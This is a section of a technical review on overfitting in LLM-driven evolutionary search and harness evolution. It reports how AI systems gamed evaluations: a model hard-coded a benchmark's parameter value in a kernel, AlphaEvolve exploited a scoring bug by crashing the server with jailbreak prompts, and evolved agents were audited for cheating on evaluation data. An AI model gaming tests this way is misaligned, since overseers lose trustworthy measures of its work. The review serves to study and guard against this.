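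The usual remedy for noise is to run each candidate several times and average the scores. In their survey *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, Jin and Branke (2005) note that averaging $n$ runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt n$. They contrast this with searches that replace a slow-to-compute score with a faster approximate model. Such a model makes the same error at every evaluation, so repeating the evaluation does not reduce it. A fixed set of cases is also an approximation of this kind, and its error is $E$. Running a candidate again on the same cases therefore reduces the noise but not the overfitting.

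Averaging repeated evaluations can even speed up overfitting, because removing noise strengthens selection on both $T$ and $E$. Suppose the score contains $T$, $E$ and fresh noise, each with standard deviation 1. The best of 10 then gains $1.54/\sqrt 3 \approx 0.89$ in $T$ and the same in $E$. With enough repeats to average the noise away, it gains 1.09 in each.

The gap grows unevenly in the loops that Hu and Tang ran. The table gives the current instruction's gap minus the starting instruction's gap, in percentage points.

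| Selection questions | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

More questions shrink $\operatorname{var}(E)$, so the rows behave as the model predicts. Growth mostly slows along each row. This must be partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and partly because these loops keep the parent until something beats it, which the toy model doesn't allow. Children may also lose some of their parent's luck. The data don't separate these explanations.

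### Why the gap often opens late

At the start of a search, candidates tend to differ greatly in true performance because some contain a useful idea and others don't. As the search uses up the easy improvements, the differences in $T$ shrink, but the differences in $E$ can persist as long as the cases have peculiarities left to fit. The next table keeps the standard deviation of $E$ at 1 and shows what one round of best-of-10 selection gains as the variation in $T$ shrinks.

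| Standard deviation of $T$ | Real share of the gain | Gain in $T$ | Gain in $E$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.53 |

In the last two rows, the measured gains are 1.72 and 1.55 per generation. Someone watching only the score would see steady progress and couldn't tell that real improvement had stopped.

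The instruction-rewriting loops also overfitted late, but in a slightly different way. In pilot runs on TREC with a small model, the first rewrites raised true accuracy by 5.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.6. Later rewrites lowered it by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The variation barely shrank, but most of the later rewrites lowered accuracy.

When most changes do harm, a child that scores higher than its parent has probably had a lucky measurement. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes true performance worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. About 16% of such changes still score higher than the parent. On average, these changes appear to improve performance by 0.53 standard deviations, although they actually reduce it by 1.

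The researchers also restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved, which amounts to starting late. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0. With 256 selection questions, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3, and accuracy on the unused questions rose by 4.3 and 1.8. Each figure is an average over only four runs. Four more runs, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, gave results in the same direction.

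### When true performance falls

In the toy model, the gap grows but true performance keeps rising. The argument so far therefore shows only that selection inflates scores. For further selection to make candidates worse, something else has to be true.

If every rewrite is equally harmful and their scores differ only by luck, a loop that accepts any measured improvement will get worse over time, even though each accepted change looks like a gain. Hu and Tang prove this for loops that draw fresh questions each time. In their experiments, performance came closer to stagnating. The exploratory runs had suggested a real loss on Banking77, but in a larger preregistered study, the loops with 16 questions ended 0.6 points below the start (standard error 0.7), while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points.

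A trade-off between $T$ and $E$ can also cause a fall. Suppose an instruction may contain at most 120 words. Hints that help with particular search questions then take up room that general advice could have used, so candidates with more $E$ tend to have less $T$. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal model to cases where the goal and the error are correlated. The share of a measured gain that is real becomes

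$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(T) + \operatorname{cov}(T,E)}{\operatorname{var}(T) + \operatorname{var}(E) + 2\operatorname{cov}(T,E)}.$$

This is negative only if the covariance is below $-\operatorname{var}(T)$, so a mild trade-off between $T$ and $E$ is not enough. It also requires $E$ to vary more than $T$. They assume the opposite, and so find no fall. For example, suppose the standard deviations of $T$ and $E$ are 1 and 2 and their correlation is −0.8. The share is then −1/3. The best of 10 candidates scores about 2.06 above the average score, but its true performance is about 0.69 below the average true performance.

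The remaining possibility is that errors are occasionally very large, as they are when a candidate exploits the evaluator. $E$ now includes points that a candidate gains through a flaw in the scoring. Suppose the original example is unchanged, except that one candidate in 1,000 exploits the evaluator and scores 100 with a true performance of 0, the average.

| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one exploits | Expected $T$ of the winner |
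| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

More search helps at first, but then undoes all of that benefit. This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates *regressional* Goodhart, the disappointment that follows from using any imperfect measure, from *extremal* Goodhart, in which strong optimisation reaches candidates for which the usual link between measure and goal no longer holds. It warns that weak optimisation may give no sign of extremal Goodhart. In the table, for example, someone who had tested up to 100 candidates would have had good reason to continue.

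El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive general results for a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. What happens under strong selection depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare:

- If the goal and the error are both normal, the expected goal keeps rising, as in the toy model.
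- If the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then stays level.
- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, under which huge values are rare but not negligible, the expected goal rises and then falls back to what picking at random would give.

In the power-law case, an extreme score almost certainly results from an extreme error, so it provides very little information about the goal. If the goal has the heavier tail instead, the highest scores belong to the best candidates, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign.

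Keeping only the top-scoring candidates can be counterproductive even when score and goal are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, this can happen when a search keeps less than about the top 14% of candidates. A search that keeps the best of 1,000 is far below that threshold, at 0.1%.

Nobody seems to have measured these tails for an evolutionary search over programs, but the impossible scores in the circle-packing runs show that the normal model can be badly wrong once exploits are possible.

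### Takeover by one inflated candidate

In the toy model, a single parent produces each generation. A population offers more protection because other lineages survive alongside one with an inflated score, but this protection may not last long.

In tournament selection, the search fills each place in the next generation by drawing two candidates at random and copying the one with the higher score. Suppose one candidate in a population of 1,000 has a score no other can match, and its descendants inherit that score. If they make up a share $p$ of the population, their expected share in the next generation is about $1 - (1-p)^2$, because they win every tournament that includes at least one of them. Starting from 1 in 1,000, they make up 64% of the population after 10 generations and 98% after 12. With tournaments of seven candidates, they reach 91% after four generations.

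The takeover does lasting damage if the winner's advantage was mostly $E$. A candidate with $T = 0$ and $E = 4$ beats one with $T = 3$ and $E = 0$, and once the second candidate's lineage has died out, the search has to rediscover all of that lineage's improvements. This happened on a small scale in the KV cache search, where a program that kept the whole cache displaced the legitimate policy. Some selection rules slow the takeover, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's preference for parents with few children.

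A loop with a single incumbent can have a similar problem, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Later candidates have to beat the incumbent's lucky score. If the incumbent has $T = 0$ and $E = 2$, a child with $T = 1$ and $E = 0$ scores 1 against the incumbent's 2 and is rejected, although it is better.

Their data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model with fresh questions. We would expect this smaller overstatement if part of the measured gain had to cancel the incumbent's luck. It is unclear whether lock-in does much harm, because the same high threshold also keeps out harmful changes. About 14% of late candidates scored slightly higher than the incumbent on the unused questions, but the differences were within the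 measurement error.

### Proposers that read the failures

A blind mutation is as likely to lower $E$ as to raise it, and only selection gives the changes a direction. A language model that reads reports of which cases failed and how can write a change aimed at those cases. In the toy model, if the reports let the language model add 0.5 to the average mutant's $E$, the gap grows by 1.59 per generation instead of 1.09. It would grow by 0.5 even if the search picked parents at random. The reports are supplied because they may also raise $T$.

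*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows how quickly a targeted change can appear. Three language models wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round of a loop, the model wrote one replacement for the current kernel, and the loop kept it if it scored better on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The model then received the speed and correctness for each configuration. The loops lasted only 10 to 15 rounds, and nobody asked the models to game the test.

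On one cryptographic task, the parameter $d$ was 2 in every search configuration. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added a branch for that value, describing the change as "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting one on the search configurations. On the held-out configuration, where $d$ was 3, it ran at 0.90 times the original speed.

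Gallego later scored the successive winners of three such runs on the held-out configuration. The two measures moved together until a change of this kind entered the current kernel, then diverged. Across all tasks, 16 of the 53 kernels that had improved by at least 5% did not keep the improvement on held-out configurations. An audit attributed two of those failures to hardware limits and the other 14 to some form of fitting to the search configurations. Random mutation would probably not produce a working special case within four rounds, but the experiment did not test this.

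The amount of feedback also limits what anyone can guarantee about the final score. Suppose that the search draws $N$ cases independently from the range that matters, and that the proposer receives $k$ bits of information about the results during the whole run. Gallego proves that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate's score exceeds its true value by more than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

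where $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. For a run of 10 rounds and 95% confidence, keeping this below a tenth of $B$ takes about 530 cases if the proposer learns only whether each candidate beat the current one. It takes about 67,000 if the proposer receives full numerical results for three configurations in every round. The kernel tasks typically had three. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a real search may overfit much less.

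In the instruction-rewriting loops, showing the model its failures on the selection questions seems to have added little to the overfitting gap. In the exploratory runs by Hu and Tang, the model read four of these failures per generation. In the later study, it read failures from a separate set of questions. After 11 to 20 generations with 16 selection questions, the gap was 16.5 points in the exploratory runs and 13.6 in the later study, with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.7. With 64 questions, the gaps were 7.3 and 7.2 points. The two designs also differed in other ways. A short general instruction has less room for special cases than a program does, which may explain the contrast with the kernels.

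A language model's prior knowledge may also reduce overfitting. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) reports that the methods Claude evolved generalised better than those from another model, gpt-oss-120B, which had followed an instruction to use at most three features. The paper conjectures that prior knowledge and selection among discrete programs together act as an implicit regulariser, discouraging overfitted solutions without an explicit penalty.

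### Weak selection and robustness to mutation

In the toy model, weaker selection slows the search but doesn't reduce the gap at any given level of true performance. Keeping the better of two mutants instead of the best of 10 adds 0.40 to each of $T$ and $E$ per generation, so both rise more slowly but still by equal amounts.

Weak selection does help if mutation reduces $E$ faster than $T$. Suppose children keep all of their parent's $T$ but only 90% of its $E$. To reach a true performance of 20, best-of-10 selection needs about 18 generations and ends with a gap of about 9. Best-of-2 selection needs about 50 generations and ends with a gap of about 4, because mutation has had more generations to reduce $E$. Weak selection is also safer when exploits are rare, as the table with 10 to 10,000 candidates showed.

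A cautious acceptance rule also weakens selection, and the evidence there seems to fit the plain model better. Hu and Tang ran some loops that accepted a change only if it passed a statistical test at the 5% level. On TREC, with the small model and 16 questions, this cut the final gap from 17.3 points to 5.9, but it also cut the real gain from 13.7 points to 6.3. The cautious loops accepted 2 changes in eight runs, against 22 for the ordinary loops.

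The idea that mutation reduces the advantage of lucky candidates has some support from *evolution strategies*, methods that usually search over lists of numbers such as the connection strengths of a neural network. In one common version, the search scores many slightly altered copies of a central candidate and moves the centre towards the copies that did well, which improves the average score of the copies. A candidate whose high score vanishes after any small change has low-scoring neighbours, so it attracts the search only weakly.

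*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) tested whether an evolution strategy produces solutions that better tolerate changes to their parameters. It added random noise to the parameters of controllers for a simulated walking humanoid, all of which had reached a reward of 6,000, and measured their performance again. Controllers trained with an evolution strategy kept their performance better than those trained with a genetic algorithm or with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method.

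That evidence concerns changes to the controller, whereas generalisation concerns changes to the situation. Jin and Branke treat the two as separate kinds of robustness. A controller can have both, for instance if its gait has enough margin for error to tolerate both a slightly wrong parameter and a slightly different floor, but neither kind guarantees the other.

In programs, robustness to mutation and generalisation can even conflict. The formula x · x + x and a stored table of the four right answers both pass all four search cases. Changing one entry of the table leaves three cases right, while changing the last x in the formula to 3 gives x · x + 3, which is right only for x = 3. By this measure the table is more robust, so a search that favoured robustness to mutation would drift towards memorising.

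Robustness to mutation can also hinder evolutionary search. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017), in *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, evolved digital circuits with two kinds of algorithm. In the first kind, several parents stay in the population and compete with one new child at a time. In the second, one parent produces several children. The first kind led circuits to compete for robustness, which they achieved by using fewer working parts, so mutations were less likely to damage them. These simple circuits seldom produced better offspring, and the algorithm with one parent performed far better.

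## How well evolved programs and agent harnesses perform on unseen tasks

Researchers encountered this problem in real software well before they used language models to write candidate programs. It arose in automated program repair, which aims to fix bugs without a programmer. GenProg, the best-known early system, used genetic programming to delete, copy and move statements in the faulty program. It favoured versions that passed more of the program's tests, and counted a version that passed all of them as a fix.

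In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg's published results, which claimed patches for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Errors in the testing scripts had let wrong outputs pass. Only 18 of the 55 bugs had a patch that gave correct outputs on the tests that guided the search, and only 2 had a correct fix. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. For example, if a program crashes while saving a file and the test checks only for a crash, a patch can pass by deleting the code that saves the file. Qi and colleagues built a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

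In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Edward Smith and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar tool on small programs written by students. They used one set of tests to search for patches and an independent set to score them. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the search tests covered more of the program. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than they did.

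Language models propose more sensible edits than random deletion, so these failure rates may not apply to newer systems.

### Contest programs on private tests

Pelleriti and colleagues collected the records of 121 evolutionary runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs used five language models and four frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which also changes its search strategy during a run. Each run had 100 iterations on one of 16 tasks. Six tasks require a mathematical construction. The other ten come from programming contests on the website AtCoder, where a program must find good solutions to many instances of an optimisation problem. A public score guides the search, while AtCoder judges programs on private tests.

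The researchers rescored 30 combinations of framework and contest problem on the private tests. They compared the starting program with the one that had the best public score at the end.

| Framework | Combinations scored | Private score rose | Private score fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the remaining 12, the private score did not change. The paper reports that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but the counts in the table show that three did. A more detailed table in the appendix lists 35 combinations instead of 30, and in that table only EvoX and OpenEvolve reach 30%. In both tables, the private score fell in nine combinations.

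Six of those nine falls are smaller than 70 points on AtCoder's rating scale, and two are 3 points or less. The other three are 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Three of the gains are also very large, at 1,606, 1,735 and 2,194 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although the public score had improved in both runs. A better public score could therefore come with a large private gain, a large private loss or no private change. The figures don't show which framework is safest, because they don't include how much the results would vary between repeat runs. Pelleriti and colleagues think the choice of problem matters more than the choice of framework, and on one problem three of the four frameworks lost points.

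The most common type of edit in these searches changed numerical constants, but edits that made the code more efficient or replaced part of the algorithm were more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

To see how much of the progress came from adjusting constants, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and gave each to a standard parameter tuner for 24 evaluations. The tuner improved 22 of them. The tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. They limit their conclusion about constants to the mathematical tasks. On a contest problem, the same tuning could overfit to the public instances, but they did not test this.

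Narrow tests can also hide specialisation. *Beyond the Hype* (Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart, 2025) compared bin-packing rules from several language-model-driven searches with simple standard rules on a large collection of benchmark instances. The simple rules generalised well across the collection, but most of the evolved rules did not. This is consistent with FunSearch's success against best fit, because the four benchmark sets in that test differed mainly in the number of items.

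### Misuse detectors for Gemini

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve an existing design, the attention probe, and it generated about 2,500 architectures and scored them on validation data. The test sets all contained different kinds of data from the training and validation sets. The table compares the starting design with the final evolved one.

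| Test | Starting probe (%) | Evolved probe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks inside very long inputs: missed | 87.9 | 4.8 |
| Known jailbreaks: missed | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories: missed | 43.4 | 27.6 |
| Harmless very long inputs: flagged | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Weighted error over all nine test sets | 3.53 | 2.53 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt reworded to get past a model's safeguards.)

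The evidence for an overall improvement is fairly strong. When the researchers resampled their results, the evolved design beat the starting one more than 96% of the time. But results were mixed on jailbreaks and harmless long inputs, which the score guiding the search left out. The evolved probe missed more of the known jailbreaks but fewer of the rewritten attacks. It also raised more false alarms on long inputs, which may be unavoidable if it is to detect attacks in them at all.

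The test error fell less than the researchers expected from the validation curve. They attribute this to noise, because a probe's training starts from random values and the search improved partly by selecting values that happened to suit the chosen metric. Scoring each architecture over several random starts reduced the problem. A much simpler program from early in the same run already had a test error of 2.87%, so it achieved about two-thirds of the final improvement. The researchers' own new designs reached 2.50% and 2.64%, which is not significantly different from the evolved probe.

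Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for better jailbreaks. It exploited the scoring code, which counted a missing reply as a success, by producing prompts so long that they crashed the server. The researchers changed the code to count missing replies as failures.

### Harnesses on held-out terminal tasks

Studies of agent harnesses have often used the same tasks to search for a harness and to report its performance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead split the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among the evolved harnesses, and 34 for the final test. An agent completes each task by typing commands, and hidden tests check the result.

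The search used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which one agent diagnoses successes and failures and another rewrites the harness. It started from a harness with a single command-line tool and was allowed five rounds, the first of which ran that starting harness. The table shows the share of the 34 test tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Starting harness (%) | Evolved harness (%) |
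| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

With 34 tasks and two runs, each model made 68 attempts, so the differences of 1.2 and −1.4 points each amount to about one attempt.

How large a true gain could this experiment have missed? If 34 tasks are a random sample and the agent solves about 63% of them, one score has a standard error of

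$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{34}} \approx 0.083,$$

or about 8 points. Comparing the two harnesses on the same tasks is more precise, because a task that is hard for both cancels out. Suppose that in any one run the harnesses get different results on a fifth of the tasks, half in each direction. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{0.2/34}$, or 7.7 points. Averaging two runs reduces it to 5.4, and averaging three models reduces it to 3.1 if all their errors are independent, which is optimistic. Even so, a true average gain of 5 points could easily have produced this flat result.

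Wang and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the method is prone to "severe overfitting". When they ran the search on all 89 tasks and measured it on those same tasks, the average single-attempt score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. With a gain of about 2 points, there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to new tasks. The flat test result is therefore at least as good evidence that this short search found few improvements of any kind as it is of overfitting. The search loop was also simple, with no penalty for large edits and only one benchmark to learn from.

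### Harness evolution against repeated attempts

A search over harnesses tries each task many times, and repeated attempts help even when the harness never changes. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore gave harness evolution and simpler methods the same budget of five attempts per task. The table gives averages over the three models on all 89 tasks.

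| Method | Without tests (%) | With tests, average attempt (%) | With tests, any of five (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |

In the column without tests, no method gets feedback on whether an attempt succeeded. After five independent attempts, the model itself judges which answer is best. This comparison is fair, and harness evolution scored below a single attempt with the starting harness. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 75.3% to 69.7%.

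The results in the columns with tests are harder to interpret because the same tests are used to select an answer and to score it. The 82.0% for independent attempts is the share of tasks on which at least one of five answers passed. The paper also reports this number as a single-attempt score and compares it with 69.7% for harness evolution, but the 69.7% doesn't benefit from selecting the best attempt. When both methods can use the tests to select an answer, independent attempts score 82.0% and harness evolution scores 79.0%. Most of that difference comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution scored slightly higher.

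People using an agent seldom have hidden tests to identify the right answer. Repeated sampling also requires five attempts on every new task, whereas evolving a better harness takes a lot of computation once, and the harness can then help with one attempt per task. The matched-budget comparison shows that a high score after harness evolution may come from the number of attempts, so only a test on new tasks can show whether the search has produced something reusable.

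### Adapting to one game at a time

The same paper reports much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Wang and colleagues used the 25 public games and allowed 2,000 actions. They started with VISTA, a strong existing harness for visual games, and disabled the part that lets it revise its memory.

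With this fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3. It averaged 59.3 when it could edit its memory during play, and 77.5 when it could also edit its skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive frames and marking routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100. But in 4 of the 25 games, Claude scored lower with full editing than with the fixed harness.

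These scores measure the value of specialising, not generalisation to unseen tasks. The agent adapts its harness to a game while playing it, and the score is the best result in that game. No experiment tested a harness evolved in one game on another. The same setup produced smaller gains on five other long games, from a benchmark called EdgeBench. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

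### Tasks gained and lost

An agent's average score can rise even as it stops solving some of the tasks it used to solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in sixteen evolved agents, one for each combination of four search methods, two starting harnesses and two benchmarks. All the agents used GPT-5.4. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking, which has 97 customer-service tasks for a bank. The searches could edit the source code of the MiniSWE harness, but with Codex they could change only the layers around the harness, such as prompts and skills. Each search ran for up to 20 generations.

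The researchers ran every starting agent and every evolved agent eight times on each task. They call the average success rate *reliability* and the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts *coverage*. Reliability rose for eleven of the sixteen agents, and coverage rose for ten. All sixteen gained some tasks and lost others. The published counts add up to 106 tasks gained and 79 lost. One banking agent's reliability rose by 5.2 points while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

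Some of this turnover must be due to chance. If an agent solves a task on 10% of its attempts, it has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If the same agent ran two batches of eight attempts, the task would be covered in one batch but not the other about half the time. Many of the 79 losses may therefore be tasks that the starting agent solved once or twice by luck.

The search used 50 training tasks and about 20 validation tasks from each benchmark. The remaining 27 banking tasks and 20 terminal tasks were the test set. The paper reports how much each set contributed to the change in reliability on the whole benchmark. Dividing each contribution by the set's share of the tasks gives the average change within that set, in percentage points.

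| Benchmark | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ³-Banking | +2.6 | +4.0 | +1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | +2.9 | −3.0 | +2.1 |

On average, a little over half of the gain on training tasks also appeared on test tasks. The drop on the 19 Terminal-Bench validation tasks shows how much scores on such small sets can vary. Test reliability rose for ten of the sixteen agents. Seven of the ten came from AHE and HyperAgents, the two methods that focus on re-engineering the agent's implementation. All four Codex agents from the other two methods, which distil lessons from past attempts, got worse on the test tasks.

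On 20 unseen terminal tasks, AHE gained about 8 points with one harness and 2.7 with the other. The flat result by Wang, Zhu and colleagues also involved AHE and GPT-5.4, but their searches were shorter and started from different harnesses. Either difference could explain the contrast. Chance could too, because a single task going from never solved to always solved adds 5 points.

Transfer to other benchmarks was weaker. The researchers ran the banking agents on τ²-bench, a related set of customer-service tasks, and the terminal agents on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks. Changes in reliability ranged from −2.3 to +3.1 points and averaged −0.1 across the sixteen agents. Coverage fell for seven of the eight banking agents and rose for seven of the eight terminal agents. A harness can apparently help an agent solve additional software tasks occasionally without raising its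 overall success rate.

The researchers also gave the starting agents a general reminder to check tools and verify results, which raised reliability by at most 0.4 points and lowered it by as much as 4.2. In fifteen of sixteen comparisons, a specific change taken from an evolved harness did better than the reminder on the benchmark where the harness had evolved.

### A case for transfer

The most favourable evidence comes from Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, who evolved harnesses for Monet, an agent belonging to their employer, Salesforce. DarwinX keeps an archive of harnesses and compares each child with its parent task by task. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in the success rate on task $t$, a child qualifies only if

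$$\sum_t \Delta_t > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \max(-\Delta_t, 0) \le \delta.$$

The child must improve overall, and its losses on individual tasks must total no more than a small tolerance $\delta$. The system retests a promising child before it can influence the search, so that one lucky attempt doesn't change the search's direction. The system can also merge harnesses that solve different tasks.

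The researchers describe the result as "general agent competence, not benchmark-specific patches". How strongly their four experiments support this depends on how well each separated the search from the test.

| Benchmark | Search tasks | Test tasks | Comparison score (%) | Evolved harness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | The same 89 | 75.5 | 83.2 |
| TerminalWorld | 94 | 41 others | 61.0 | 68.3 |
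| WebArena-Infinity | 300 synthetic | 1,260 real, in the same applications | 43.5 | 93.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | None | 500 | 80.8, from a different harness | 84.2 |

The Terminal-Bench result provides no evidence about performance on unseen tasks. It may also reflect more than the harness, because the results table lists the model's effort setting as "high" for the evolved agent and "default" for the original.

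TerminalWorld is a proper held-out test within one kind of task, but a small one. With Claude Opus 4.8, the evolved harness solved 28 of the 41 test tasks, compared with 25 for the original. With GPT-5.5 it solved 23, compared with 20, although three of the original's failures there were infrastructure errors. Even if the 28 included all 25 tasks the original solved, which is the most favourable possibility, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, so the three extra tasks could easily be chance. On the subset of tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 50.5% to 100%, a gain of 49.5 points compared with 7.3 on the test tasks. This suggests substantial overfitting, although the difference between the gains isn't an exact measure of it because the subset changed during the run.

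WebArena-Infinity gives much stronger evidence. Its tasks use web applications such as an email client and an invoicing system. The researchers generated the 300 practice tasks from descriptions of the applications, without using the benchmark's own tasks, and a language model graded the attempts. The final test used new tasks and graded them with fixed checks instead of a language model. The score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, which is far too large a rise to be luck with 1,260 tasks.

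An audit also makes an exploit less likely. The researchers checked whether the agent had cheated, for example by reading the evaluation data or directly altering an application's stored state, and counted any success it got by cheating as a failure. Invalid attempts fell from 293 to 17, though some of that drop may be due to new safeguards in the running system rather than to the harness.

The gain was large partly because the starting harness was weak. Monet was originally a coding agent, and the researchers had only recently given it control of a browser. Browser Use, an existing harness for web tasks, scored 86.1% with the same model. The evolved harness scored 6.9 points higher, so most of its improvement only brought it level with an existing tool. The search also used the same ten applications as the test. The results therefore show that the improvement carries over to new tasks in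 those applications, but the experiment did not test unfamiliar ones.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, is the test furthest from the tasks used in evolution. The researchers ran the harness evolved on Terminal-Bench without changes, and it solved 421 issues, scoring 3.4 points higher than a harness designed for such repairs. The evolved harness is therefore competitive on a different benchmark. But the researchers didn't compare it with the original Monet, which might have scored just as well, so it is unclear whether evolution caused the advantage.

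Zhang, Dai and colleagues report an average gain of about 17 points across the four experiments. That average includes a test on the search tasks and a comparison with a different harness. Without WebArena-Infinity, it would be about 6 points.

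## Choosing the final solution on unseen data

An evolutionary search usually returns the candidate with the highest search score. The winner's curse probably inflates that score, so another candidate from the same run may be better.

Suppose the best candidates of generations 10, 30 and 50 score 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93 on the search cases, but their true performance is 0.75, 0.79 and 0.76. Choosing by search score gives the candidate from generation 50, while choosing by score on a large enough validation set would give the one from generation 30. Fitness still depends only on the search cases, so validation affects the final choice but not which candidates evolve. It therefore can't help if the run never produced a general solution.

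Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, point out that FunSearch and similar systems do not choose their final solution on unseen data. They tested this step on constraint models, which are formal descriptions of scheduling, packing or design problems that a solver program reads. Two correct models of the same problem can take very different times to solve. In each run, a language model wrote 100 versions of a model, and the search timed them on eight training instances. They then timed every version that had set a new speed record, along with the original model, on eight validation instances and kept the fastest as the final answer.

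This rule gave a higher average speedup on separate test instances than keeping the version that was fastest in training, for all ten search strategies in the study. Part of the benefit came from having the original model as a fallback, which was used in 67 of the 240 runs. In 29 of the other 173 runs, the model selected using eight validation instances was no faster than the original on the test instances.

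### Three places to lose generalisation

Igel (2012), in *A Note on Generalization Loss When Evolving Adaptive Pattern Recognition Systems*, analysed searches whose candidates are themselves learning systems, such as classifiers. These searches use data for three purposes, and can overfit in each:

- *Training data* set the parameters of each candidate. A flexible classifier can fit the noise in them.
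- *Evaluation data*, which Igel also calls test data, supply the fitness. No classifier trains on them, but the search selects on them in every generation, so the process as a whole learns from both sets. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the evaluation set, doesn't prevent this because the same cases return in the next generation.
- *Final-selection data* determine which candidate to keep. The winner's curse applies to this choice too.

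A search can overfit to the final set too, but Igel argues that the set is still useful because it serves for one decision instead of hundreds, and that decision can involve few candidates. He recommends shortlisting promising candidates, such as the best of each generation, choosing among them on an untouched final set, and measuring the chosen solution on another set. Automated research systems can break the rule of keeping selection and measurement separate. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that test results influenced how the systems it tested chose among finished experiments, even when training and validation results favoured a different choice.

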